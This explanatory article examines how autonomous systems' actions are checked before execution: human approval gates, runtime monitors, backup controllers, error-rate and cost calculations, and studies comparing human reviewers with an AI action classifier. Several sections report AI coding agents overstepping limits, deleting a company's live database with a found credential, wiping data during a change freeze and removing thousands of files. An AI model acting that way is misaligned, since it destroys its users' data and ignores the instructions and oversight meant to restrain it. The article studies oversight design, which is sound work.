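# Checking an autonomous system's actions before they happen: human approval, runtime monitors and the safety case for acting without sign-off

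## What it means to check an action before it happens

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal that people have set. Such systems fly airliners for most of a flight, trade securities, adjust insulin doses, and write and run software. Their designers often add a check after the system chooses an action and before it acts. A person may have to approve the action, the action may have to satisfy a fixed rule, a simpler controller may be ready to take over, or another AI model may decide whether to allow the action. These checks differ in speed and in the mistakes they let through. Anyone who wants to remove human approval has to show that the remaining safeguards are good enough.

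Two actions, one real and one invented, illustrate the terms. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. In the invented example, a driverless vehicle travels at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) toward a wall 60 meters away. Its brakes can slow it by 8 meters per second every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop. It can therefore travel another 35 meters, which takes 1.75 seconds, before it must start braking.

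Each action passes through four stages. The *proposal* is the action the system has selected but not begun, such as the agent's request to delete a storage volume or the driving computer's command to hold the current speed. *Permission* is whatever lets the proposal go ahead. During *execution*, the provider's servers or the motor carry out the action. The *effect* is the change in the world, such as missing rental records or a vehicle closer to the wall.

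At PocketOS, the agent's permission to delete the database depended on a token, which is a long password for programs. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found the token on the user's machine, and Railway's programming interface accepted its request as it would have accepted one from a routine deployment script. A valid token shows that the sender holds the right credential, but not that anybody wants the database deleted. Nobody had asked for that here, and the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem.

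A written instruction or a declared freeze on changes is not a check in this sense either. It can make a bad proposal less likely, but it doesn't block one that the agent makes anyway. Chandler reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. In an earlier case covered by Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin said that an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a declared freeze on all changes.

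### Gates, monitors and backups

An *approval gate* is a point at which a proposed action waits until a person, the *reviewer*, permits or refuses it. Railway already had one in its dashboard, where a customer's changes collect in a list for the customer to review and take effect only when the customer presses "deploy." The agent sent its request to an older interface that had no approval gate.

A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks, while a system runs, whether a stated condition holds or is about to fail. In the vehicle, it could be a few lines of code that compare the distance to the wall with the stopping distance many times a second. Some monitors only sound an alarm. When a monitor can also change or replace an unsafe command before it takes effect, engineers call this *runtime assurance*.

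The vehicle needs that extra power because it cannot wait. A deletion can be held at a gate without harming anyone, but if the vehicle's next command is refused, it keeps rolling toward the wall. A *backup controller* has to supply a better command. This is a simpler component that engineers trust to keep the system safe, here by braking in a straight line. In the Simplex architecture, it takes over from the *untrusted controller*, the capable component whose safety nobody has established, while braking can still prevent a crash.

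Each of these parts needs to be justified by separate evidence. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The vehicle's safety case would have to include evidence about how its brakes perform on the roads where it will drive. On ice, where braking slows the vehicle by only 2 meters per second each second, the stopping distance grows from 25 meters to 100, and a monitor that still used the dry-road figure would raise an alarm long after it was too late to stop.

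### What tests, audits and off switches do instead

Testing before deployment helps people decide whether to release the system at all. Testers try a sample of situations and infer how the system will behave in the rest. A check before execution instead evaluates one action in the circumstances of the moment. An agent can pass a thousand trials on practice databases and then find a token that gives it access to a real one.

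An audit examines the record after an action has happened. It can establish the cause and lead to repairs. Railway changed its interface within days, which helps later customers.

An off switch stops everything a system would do next, not only the harmful action. It depends on someone noticing the problem, and it cannot recall a request that has already gone out. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. If the deletions ran at an even pace, a user who hit the switch after ten seconds would still have lost nearly 5,000 files. Stopping the agent afterwards would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single request did the damage, and cutting power to the vehicle's motor is not the same as braking.

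### Consent and exception

The usual vocabulary for dividing a decision between a person and a machine comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything; at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. Most people know the scale in a condensed wording from 2000, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the computer offers. For checks on actions, the middle of the scale matters most:

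- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- Level 7: the computer acts, then always informs the person.

Above that, the person hears about the action only on request (level 8) or only if the computer so decides (level 9).

Level 5 is *management by consent*, in which the machine acts only after a person agrees. Level 6 is *management by exception*, in which the machine acts unless a person intervenes. In practice, they differ when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the reviewer is away when an agent proposes to delete a database, a level 5 agent leaves the database alone, while a level 6 agent deletes it when the timer runs out. Level 7 counts as management by exception only if the notice arrives while there is still something to prevent or reverse.

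A veto also has to be practical for a person to use. Piper, a maker of light aircraft, once fitted its Arrow models with a device that automatically lowered the landing gear when it sensed low engine power and low airspeed, to stop pilots from landing with the wheels up. A pilot who wanted to fly slowly at altitude with the gear retracted had to keep pressing a bypass switch, which was awkward when flying the aircraft took both hands.

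*Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78% of them at least once. A survey of preferences can't show which arrangement prevents more accidents, but it does suggest that the people who would have to give consent think it is worth the effort for some actions and not for others. Air traffic control has faced the same choice. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied proposals that would give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and leave the controller to manage the exceptions.

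Johnson and colleagues point out that the original title of Sheridan and Verplank's scale restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step." So it makes little sense to call a whole coding agent "level 6." The same agent might read files at level 7 and wait at level 5 before it deletes any. The 1978 table also broke each level down into functions, including selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. The first three line up well with proposal, permission and execution. The table had no function for stopping an action, although the original level 6 had the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it." The condensed version requires less of the designer, because it gives the person only a restricted time to veto, which a two-second countdown would satisfy.

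### Counting the errors

Any check can allow a harmful action or block a harmless one, and it takes four rates to describe how often these errors happen. The numbers below are from an invented example in which a fairly good check reviews 1,000 proposed actions, 20 of them harmful.

| | Check stops it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
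| All actions | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful actions that the check stops, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the check stops, here 49 of 980, or 5%. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses every action also stops every harmful one.

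Of the 67 actions that the check stops, only 18 are harmful, about 27%. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, that share is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The share of stops that are justified falls quickly as harm gets rarer. If the base rate drops to 0.2%, 10,000 actions will contain 20 harmful ones. The same check will still catch 18 of them, but it will also stop 499 harmless actions, so only about one stop in 29 will be justified. The check's error rates have not changed, though it looks worse to the person who has to deal with the stops.

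These rates count every action equally, regardless of the stakes. A detection rate of 90% offers little reassurance if one of the two misses in the table is the deletion of a company's database. False alarms can also be dangerous when the check itself can act. Some propeller aircraft have a system that detects a loss of thrust after takeoff and turns the failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the airflow without the pilot's approval, because the drag from an idle propeller at that moment makes the aircraft hard to control. Several accidents followed when such systems shut down engines that were working properly.

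### When the check has to come first

A check has to come before the action if noticing a mistake, deciding what to do and undoing it would take longer than the effect stays reversible. If there is time for all three, a check afterward may be enough. A check beforehand must also finish before the delay itself does harm.

Railway's own product shows how much the harm from a mistaken action depends on whether it can be undone. Until the PocketOS case, a customer who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Afterward, Abdelwahab writes, the company extended the 48 hours to both. If the same agent made the same mistake with the same token, a customer who noticed the next morning could still undo the deletion.

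Reversibility is not always clear-cut, though. PocketOS got its data back, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the provider's first messages had suggested that neither the database nor any backup was recoverable. An undo that nobody knows about is a poor basis for letting an agent act freely. The recovery also could not reverse the outage, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put at 30 hours. Some effects, such as the publication of a password, cannot be undone at all.

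For the vehicle, the second condition determines what kind of check is possible. Suppose a person needs 1.5 seconds to see the problem and hit the brake. The vehicle travels 30 meters in that time and another 25 while braking, so it stops 5 meters short of the wall. If the person takes 2 seconds, the vehicle needs 65 meters to stop and hits the wall. With a monitor that reacts in a tenth of a second, it travels only 2 meters before braking. A person can't approve every command in time, so either a machine has to do the checking or a person has to approve something larger in advance, such as the route.

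Early approval has its own difficulty. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, notes that navigation data entered before an aircraft taxis may not affect its path until many hours into the flight. Olson argues that this delay makes a wrong entry harder to detect, even though it in principle leaves hours to catch it, because memory fades and, on long flights, a relief crew may be watching the result of someone else's input.

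### An early machine check

Machines were checking actions well before computers existed. A railway interlocking links the signals at a junction to the points, the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another. A signalman cannot set a signal to let a train proceed until the interlocking has confirmed that the route is free of conflicting movements. In a lever frame, the signal lever will not move while the points are set the wrong way. The signalman proposes an action by pulling the lever, and the frame allows or blocks it depending on the positions of the other levers. Britain made interlocking compulsory, along with other safety measures, in the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, after the Armagh rail disaster that year.

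Human approval worked alongside mechanical interlocking. Under the British block system, a signalman offered each train by telegraph to the colleague at the next signal box, who accepted it only if the section of track between them was clear. That answer depended on the colleague's attention and memory, and a purely mechanical interlocking could not correct it because it could not detect trains. Signalmen did forget trains standing on the line, sometimes within sight of the box, and a series of accidents followed. The railways responded with Rule 55. When a signal held a train, the driver had to send a crew member to the signal box to make sure the signalman knew the train was there and to sign the register. The driver had to do this within three minutes in clear weather and immediately in rain, snow or fog.

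## The argument for human approval and what an approval is worth

Rule 55 patched one weakness in a human check, the signalman's memory. An approval gate has several such weak points, because the argument for it rests on six premises:

1. The reviewer sees the action that will actually run.
2. The reviewer can tell a harmful action from a harmless one.
3. The reviewer is paying attention.
4. The reviewer has enough time to decide.
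5. The reviewer is free to refuse.
6. Holding the action back does no harm in the meantime.

If all six hold, harmful actions stop at the gate and harmless ones go ahead after a short delay. Each of them can fail.

### Six ways to fail

Reviewers often approve a description of an action, and the description can be wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise AI agents that booked travel, edited images and did other multi-step tasks. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actual actions. In one travel task, the log gave July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. Anyone who approved that step from the log alone would have approved the wrong start date.

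Even an accurate record doesn't help a reviewer who misunderstands it. In August 2020, according to the law firm Herrick, Citibank meant to send a $7.8 million interest payment from the cosmetics company Revlon to its lenders, but instead wired them nearly $1 billion of its own money, the entire principal of the loan. *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, from Armstrong Teasdale, describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure, in which one person entered the payment, a second verified it and a third gave final approval. None of them caught the error. The principal was supposed to go to an internal account, but the law firm Cadwalader explains that the bank's software sent every payment out as an external wire unless someone overrode that default. Adding a reviewer helps less when reviewers misunderstand the software in the same way, because they will miss the same errors. If two reviewers each missed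 one error in five and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in 25.

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency, but video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until just before the impact, as Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*. This was management by exception, so the car kept going unless the driver intervened. An approval gate at least requires a response, though a reviewer can approve out of habit.

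Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, is an extreme example of approval with too little time for review. The proposed action was a denial, and a doctor had to approve or stop it. Internal records reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, by Becker's, quotes a former Cigna physician: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

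Some reviewers can't take more time without risking their jobs. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorize an expensive treatment in advance. Colleagues told Day, a medical director there, that they couldn't do the job well in that time. Cigna pressed Day to work faster and threatened dismissal, according to a report republished by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Cigna has defended its bulk-denial program as a way to speed up the approval of certain routine claims. Still, reviewers who could be fired for slowing down are not free to refuse in the way the argument for human approval requires.

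The last premise failed for a student pilot who blacked out in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 G. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the unconscious student to recover. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that the student was less than four seconds from death when the jet's automatic ground-collision system rolled it upright and climbed. That system compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. It warns the pilot first and takes control if the pilot does nothing. If it had waited for the pilot's approval, the jet would have hit the ground. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system has saved 13 pilots.

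Premises 1 to 5 together determine the detection rate, so modest weaknesses in them compound. If each premise holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it hold, the reviewer will stop 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of harmful actions.

### What a signature is for

Organizations also seek human approval for reasons other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why lawmakers might put a person into an automated decision, including some that have little to do with accuracy, such as preserving jobs. For approval of individual actions, the four most important functions are catching errors, expressing consent, assigning responsibility and slowing the system down.

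Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the audit doesn't show how much of the lower error rate came from the reviewers, but it does show that many false accusations got through despite review.

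An approval can be valid consent and still prevent nothing. The owner of a database, for example, can knowingly approve its deletion and regret it the next day. Crootof and colleagues don't list consent as a separate role; the closest is the dignitary role, which concerns respect for the people a decision affects. At Citibank, the approvals weren't even valid consent, because the staff had agreed to one transaction and the software carried out another. Undoing it took two years. A trial court let the lenders keep the money before an appeals court ordered them, in September 2022, to return about $500 million.

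Many states require a medical director to review a patient's file before an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds. Each Cigna denial carried a doctor's name, which assigned responsibility for the decision. But the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, so they can't have caught many errors.

A gate can also be useful simply because people are slow. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to restrain high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. This would slow the market even if the approvers never refused a trade. A timer could add the same delay for less money, so anyone who defends a gate for this reason should explain why a person is needed to create the delay.

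These functions make different demands on the reviewer. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who is supposed to correct errors must be able to change the result, while a person who is there only to absorb liability may need no power at all. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies this power formally, using the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can stop at certain points and put a question to an outside source, in this case a person. The classification depends on how the person's answer can affect the output.

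- In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the program finish or halt it. A driver accepts the one route on offer or ignores it.
- In an *endpoint action*, the program hands the last step to the person. The driver picks one of several routes.
- In *involved interaction*, the person's answers shape the work as it proceeds. The driver explains the purpose of the trip, and the program may end up recommending a train.

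An ordinary approval gate is trivial monitoring by this definition. The reviewer can prevent a disaster by rejecting a bad plan, but cannot improve the plan. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to notice and repair a problem. They acknowledge that the outcome becomes harder to predict and explain as more of it depends on the person's answers.

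### Blame without control

A person can be held responsible for a machine they had little control over. Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and ran it.

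At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. They had no direct indicator of the water level and inferred it from the level in another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. After the Uber crash, the local police chief similarly said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking.

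Certification can build this pattern into a system in advance. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. It can meet that standard even when the handover goes terribly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can be judged to have failed. An organization that treats every approved action as properly checked puts its reviewers in the same position.

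Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. Elish chose these cases to explain a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. They also involve operators rather than people who approve single actions.

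Blaming the reviewer is also sometimes fair. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. These conditions are close to the premises of the argument for approval, so an employer that wants a reviewer to be truly accountable has to provide most of what the reviewer would need to catch errors.

### When a gate pays for itself

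An approval's value for catching errors can be calculated. Let *p* be the base rate (the earlier formula called it *b*), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Let *H* be the average harm from a harmful action that goes ahead, *B* the loss from wrongly refusing a harmless one, and *c* the burden of a review, including the delay.

Without a gate, the expected loss per action is *pH*. With a gate, some harmful actions still get through, some harmless ones don't, and every action costs a review. The gate pays when

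*pH* > *p*(1 − *d*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*.

Subtracting the harm that gets through from both sides leaves the break-even rule:

*pdH* > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*.

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of wrong refusals and of the reviewer's time. Take an invented gate with *d* = 0.8, *H* = $50,000, *f* = 0.02, *B* = $5 and *c* = $1, at two different base rates:

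| | 1 harmful action in 1,000 | 1 harmful action in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per action | $40.00 | $0.40 |
| Cost per action | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Net value per action | +$38.90 | −$0.70 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 3.8% | 0.04% |

With these costs and error rates, the gate breaks even when about one action in 36,000 is harmful. In the profitable case, the reviewer refuses roughly 25 harmless actions for each harmful one, but the gate is still worth 36 times what it costs. The proportion of wrong refusals is therefore a poor guide to whether a gate is worth keeping.

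At the lower base rate, the gate would be worth its cost if *H*, the average harm, exceeded about $137,500, so it can make sense to require approval before an agent deletes a database but not before it edits files. A reliable undo reduces *H*, and with it the value of asking first. The calculation also assumes that one party bears all the costs. An insurer pays for its doctors' time, but a wrong denial leaves the patient with the bill. A gate that is worth its cost overall may therefore not seem worth the money to the company that has to run it.

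### How asking more often can catch less

So far the detection rate has been fixed, but a reviewer with 500 requests a day will probably read each one less carefully than a reviewer with 50. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a risk score puts 8 of the harmful ones among the top 50. A reviewer who sees only those 50 and detects 90% of the harmful ones will stop 7.2 a day on average. If the same reviewer has to review all 500 and detection drops to 50%, the average falls to 5, even though the other 450 requests include two more harmful actions. Reviewing more requests stops fewer harmful actions whenever the detection rate falls by a larger factor than the number of harmful actions under review rises.

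Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes until the number of requests exceeded its capacity. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a floor of 20%. Turan then looked for the share of actions to send for review that would let the fewest dangerous ones through.

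| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a modeling result, not a human study. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says that the existence of a best point below 100% follows from that assumption. The percentages also wouldn't carry over to ordinary work, because 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. The simulation does show that a real study would have to measure how fast detection falls as requests accumulate.

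Turan also raises a problem for any calculation with *d* and *f*, which both depend on someone having decided which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. It labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Language models playing roles are a weak substitute for human reviewers, but people with different tolerance for risk could plausibly disagree in the same way.

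### Choosing the moment to ask

If attention is limited, the timing of requests matters as well as their number. Zhou and colleagues found that when people checked an agent's work only at the end and something was wrong, they usually looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight participants disliked having to wait until the end.

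From this routine, the researchers built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the expected time for finishing a task correctly. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to the end of the task is then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time the check takes. *D* is the time to search from step *i* + 1 to the mistake, *F* the time to explain the fix, and *R* the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*. *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time from a confirmed step *k* to the end. The program starts at the last step, which the user always checks, and works backward to find the best next checkpoint from every position. Checks move closer together where the agent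 is more likely to make a mistake, and further apart when checking is slow or repairs are quick.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but they added 4.5% when it came late.

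The study provides good evidence about saving time but little about preventing harm. The checks came after the steps had run, and the only consequence of an error was the time needed to redo them. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so the experiment couldn't show whether people stay alert when almost every request is harmless.

Following the same model would be dangerous when an action is irreversible. In a simulated 16-step task where the agent got each step right 99% of the time, the fastest schedule had a single check at the end. If step 7 deleted a database, the user would find out nine steps later. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions count money and risk as well as time, and possibly include mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears.

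## Whether reviewers notice a harmful action

An approval gate protects against rare harm only if the reviewer is still reading requests when a harmful one arrives. Testing this requires hiding a dangerous request in a long series of harmless ones. Anthropic ran such a test on users of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, the company replaced that default for most subscribers with an *action classifier*, an AI model that permits or blocks the agent's proposed actions. It published the experiment to support that decision.

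### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

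According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
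| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who checked every command the classifier allowed would have added little here. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, which would have brought the total stopped to 943 and raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

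Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulation had to assume a fatigue curve, whereas this test measured two points on one. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the late group may have included more testers who clicked through quickly, and part of the drop would come from differences between testers rather than from time spent working.

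The hypothetical gate assumed that reviewers detect 80% of harmful actions, and it broke even when one action in 36,000 was harmful. The break-even rate is about one in 6,200 if reviewers detect 13.6%, and about one in 2,300 if they detect 5%, so even a reviewer who misses most harmful actions can be worth having. But where one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer with 13.6% detection prevents $6.80 of harm per action, while an organization that assumed 80% would expect $40.

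### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, so the share of dangerous commands caught in real work could be higher. It could also be lower, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted command was clearly dangerous, which real mistakes often aren't. Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the data whether everyone catches about one in seven or a few careful people catch nearly every one they see. Anthropic calls the testers professionals but gives no breakdown of their experience.

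The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete, because Anthropic published no false alarm rate from this experiment for either the reviewers or the classifier. Evidence from ordinary use suggests that the classifier doesn't block indiscriminately. At the payroll company Gusto, only about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, though this figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

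Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the company's, the software developer Willison (2026) nevertheless readily accepted the central claim, writing, "Confirmation fatigue is real." Willison objected that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asked for independent confirmation of separate results on attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

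Data from real sessions agree with the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, looking for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm of this kind, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in one mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of the flagged sessions in that mode.

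Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). This is weak evidence of inattention on its own, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts, which is more telling because it shows that they don't approve everything out of habit. But people can reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, and the 3% of commands they refuse may have little to do with danger either.

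The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with the experiment only if those reviews differ from the ones it tested, for instance because they are rare and the reviewer expects trouble.

### When people expect trouble

People do much better when they are looking for danger and it comes up often. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew that the point of the game was to spot them. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine.

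In a controlled study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that overreached and refused about 6% of the necessary ones.

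| Test | Share of requests that were harmful or out of bounds | Share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters's players | About 34% | About 66% |

The tests differed in much more than the frequency of bad requests. Wauters's players volunteered for a security game. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, and some may have noticed an extra action and liked it. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that item, the group stopped about 68% of the extra actions. Still, the results for obviously destructive commands suggest that many people can recognize them, so Anthropic's testers may have lacked attention rather than knowledge.

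Yan's study also gives reason to doubt that asking less often is enough to make people careful. For a second group of 44, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants read far fewer harmless requests, yet they stopped 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the people who saw everything. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked. It approved 66.8% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. An 18-action session is probably too short for fatigue to build up, so the study doesn't rule out that asking less often would help over a full working day.

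### Why rare harms get past people

Research from long before AI agents describes three effects that could explain the low detection rate.

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. When tools were rare, they gave up on a picture in less time than it usually took them to find a tool. In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people could still tell targets from clutter just as well when targets were rare, but were less willing to report one, so they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer with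 the same tendency would approve more of the harmful actions and interrupt fewer of the harmless ones, so the approval process would appear to run more smoothly.

People also gradually stop noticing a prompt that looks the same every time, which psychologists call *habituation*. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling after that. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment by several of the same researchers. Participants installed apps on their phones and decided whether to heed warnings about risky permissions. The share who heeded them fell from 87% to 64%.

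People do heed some browser warnings, however. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked past a quarter or fewer of the warnings about malware and phishing, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate. Because users responded so differently to warnings in the same browser, a warning's content and design must matter as well as the person reading it.

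*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's judgment instead of checking for oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students watched gauges in a simulated flight task. Without an automated aid, they responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. With an aid that was usually right but failed to announce these events, they responded to 59%.

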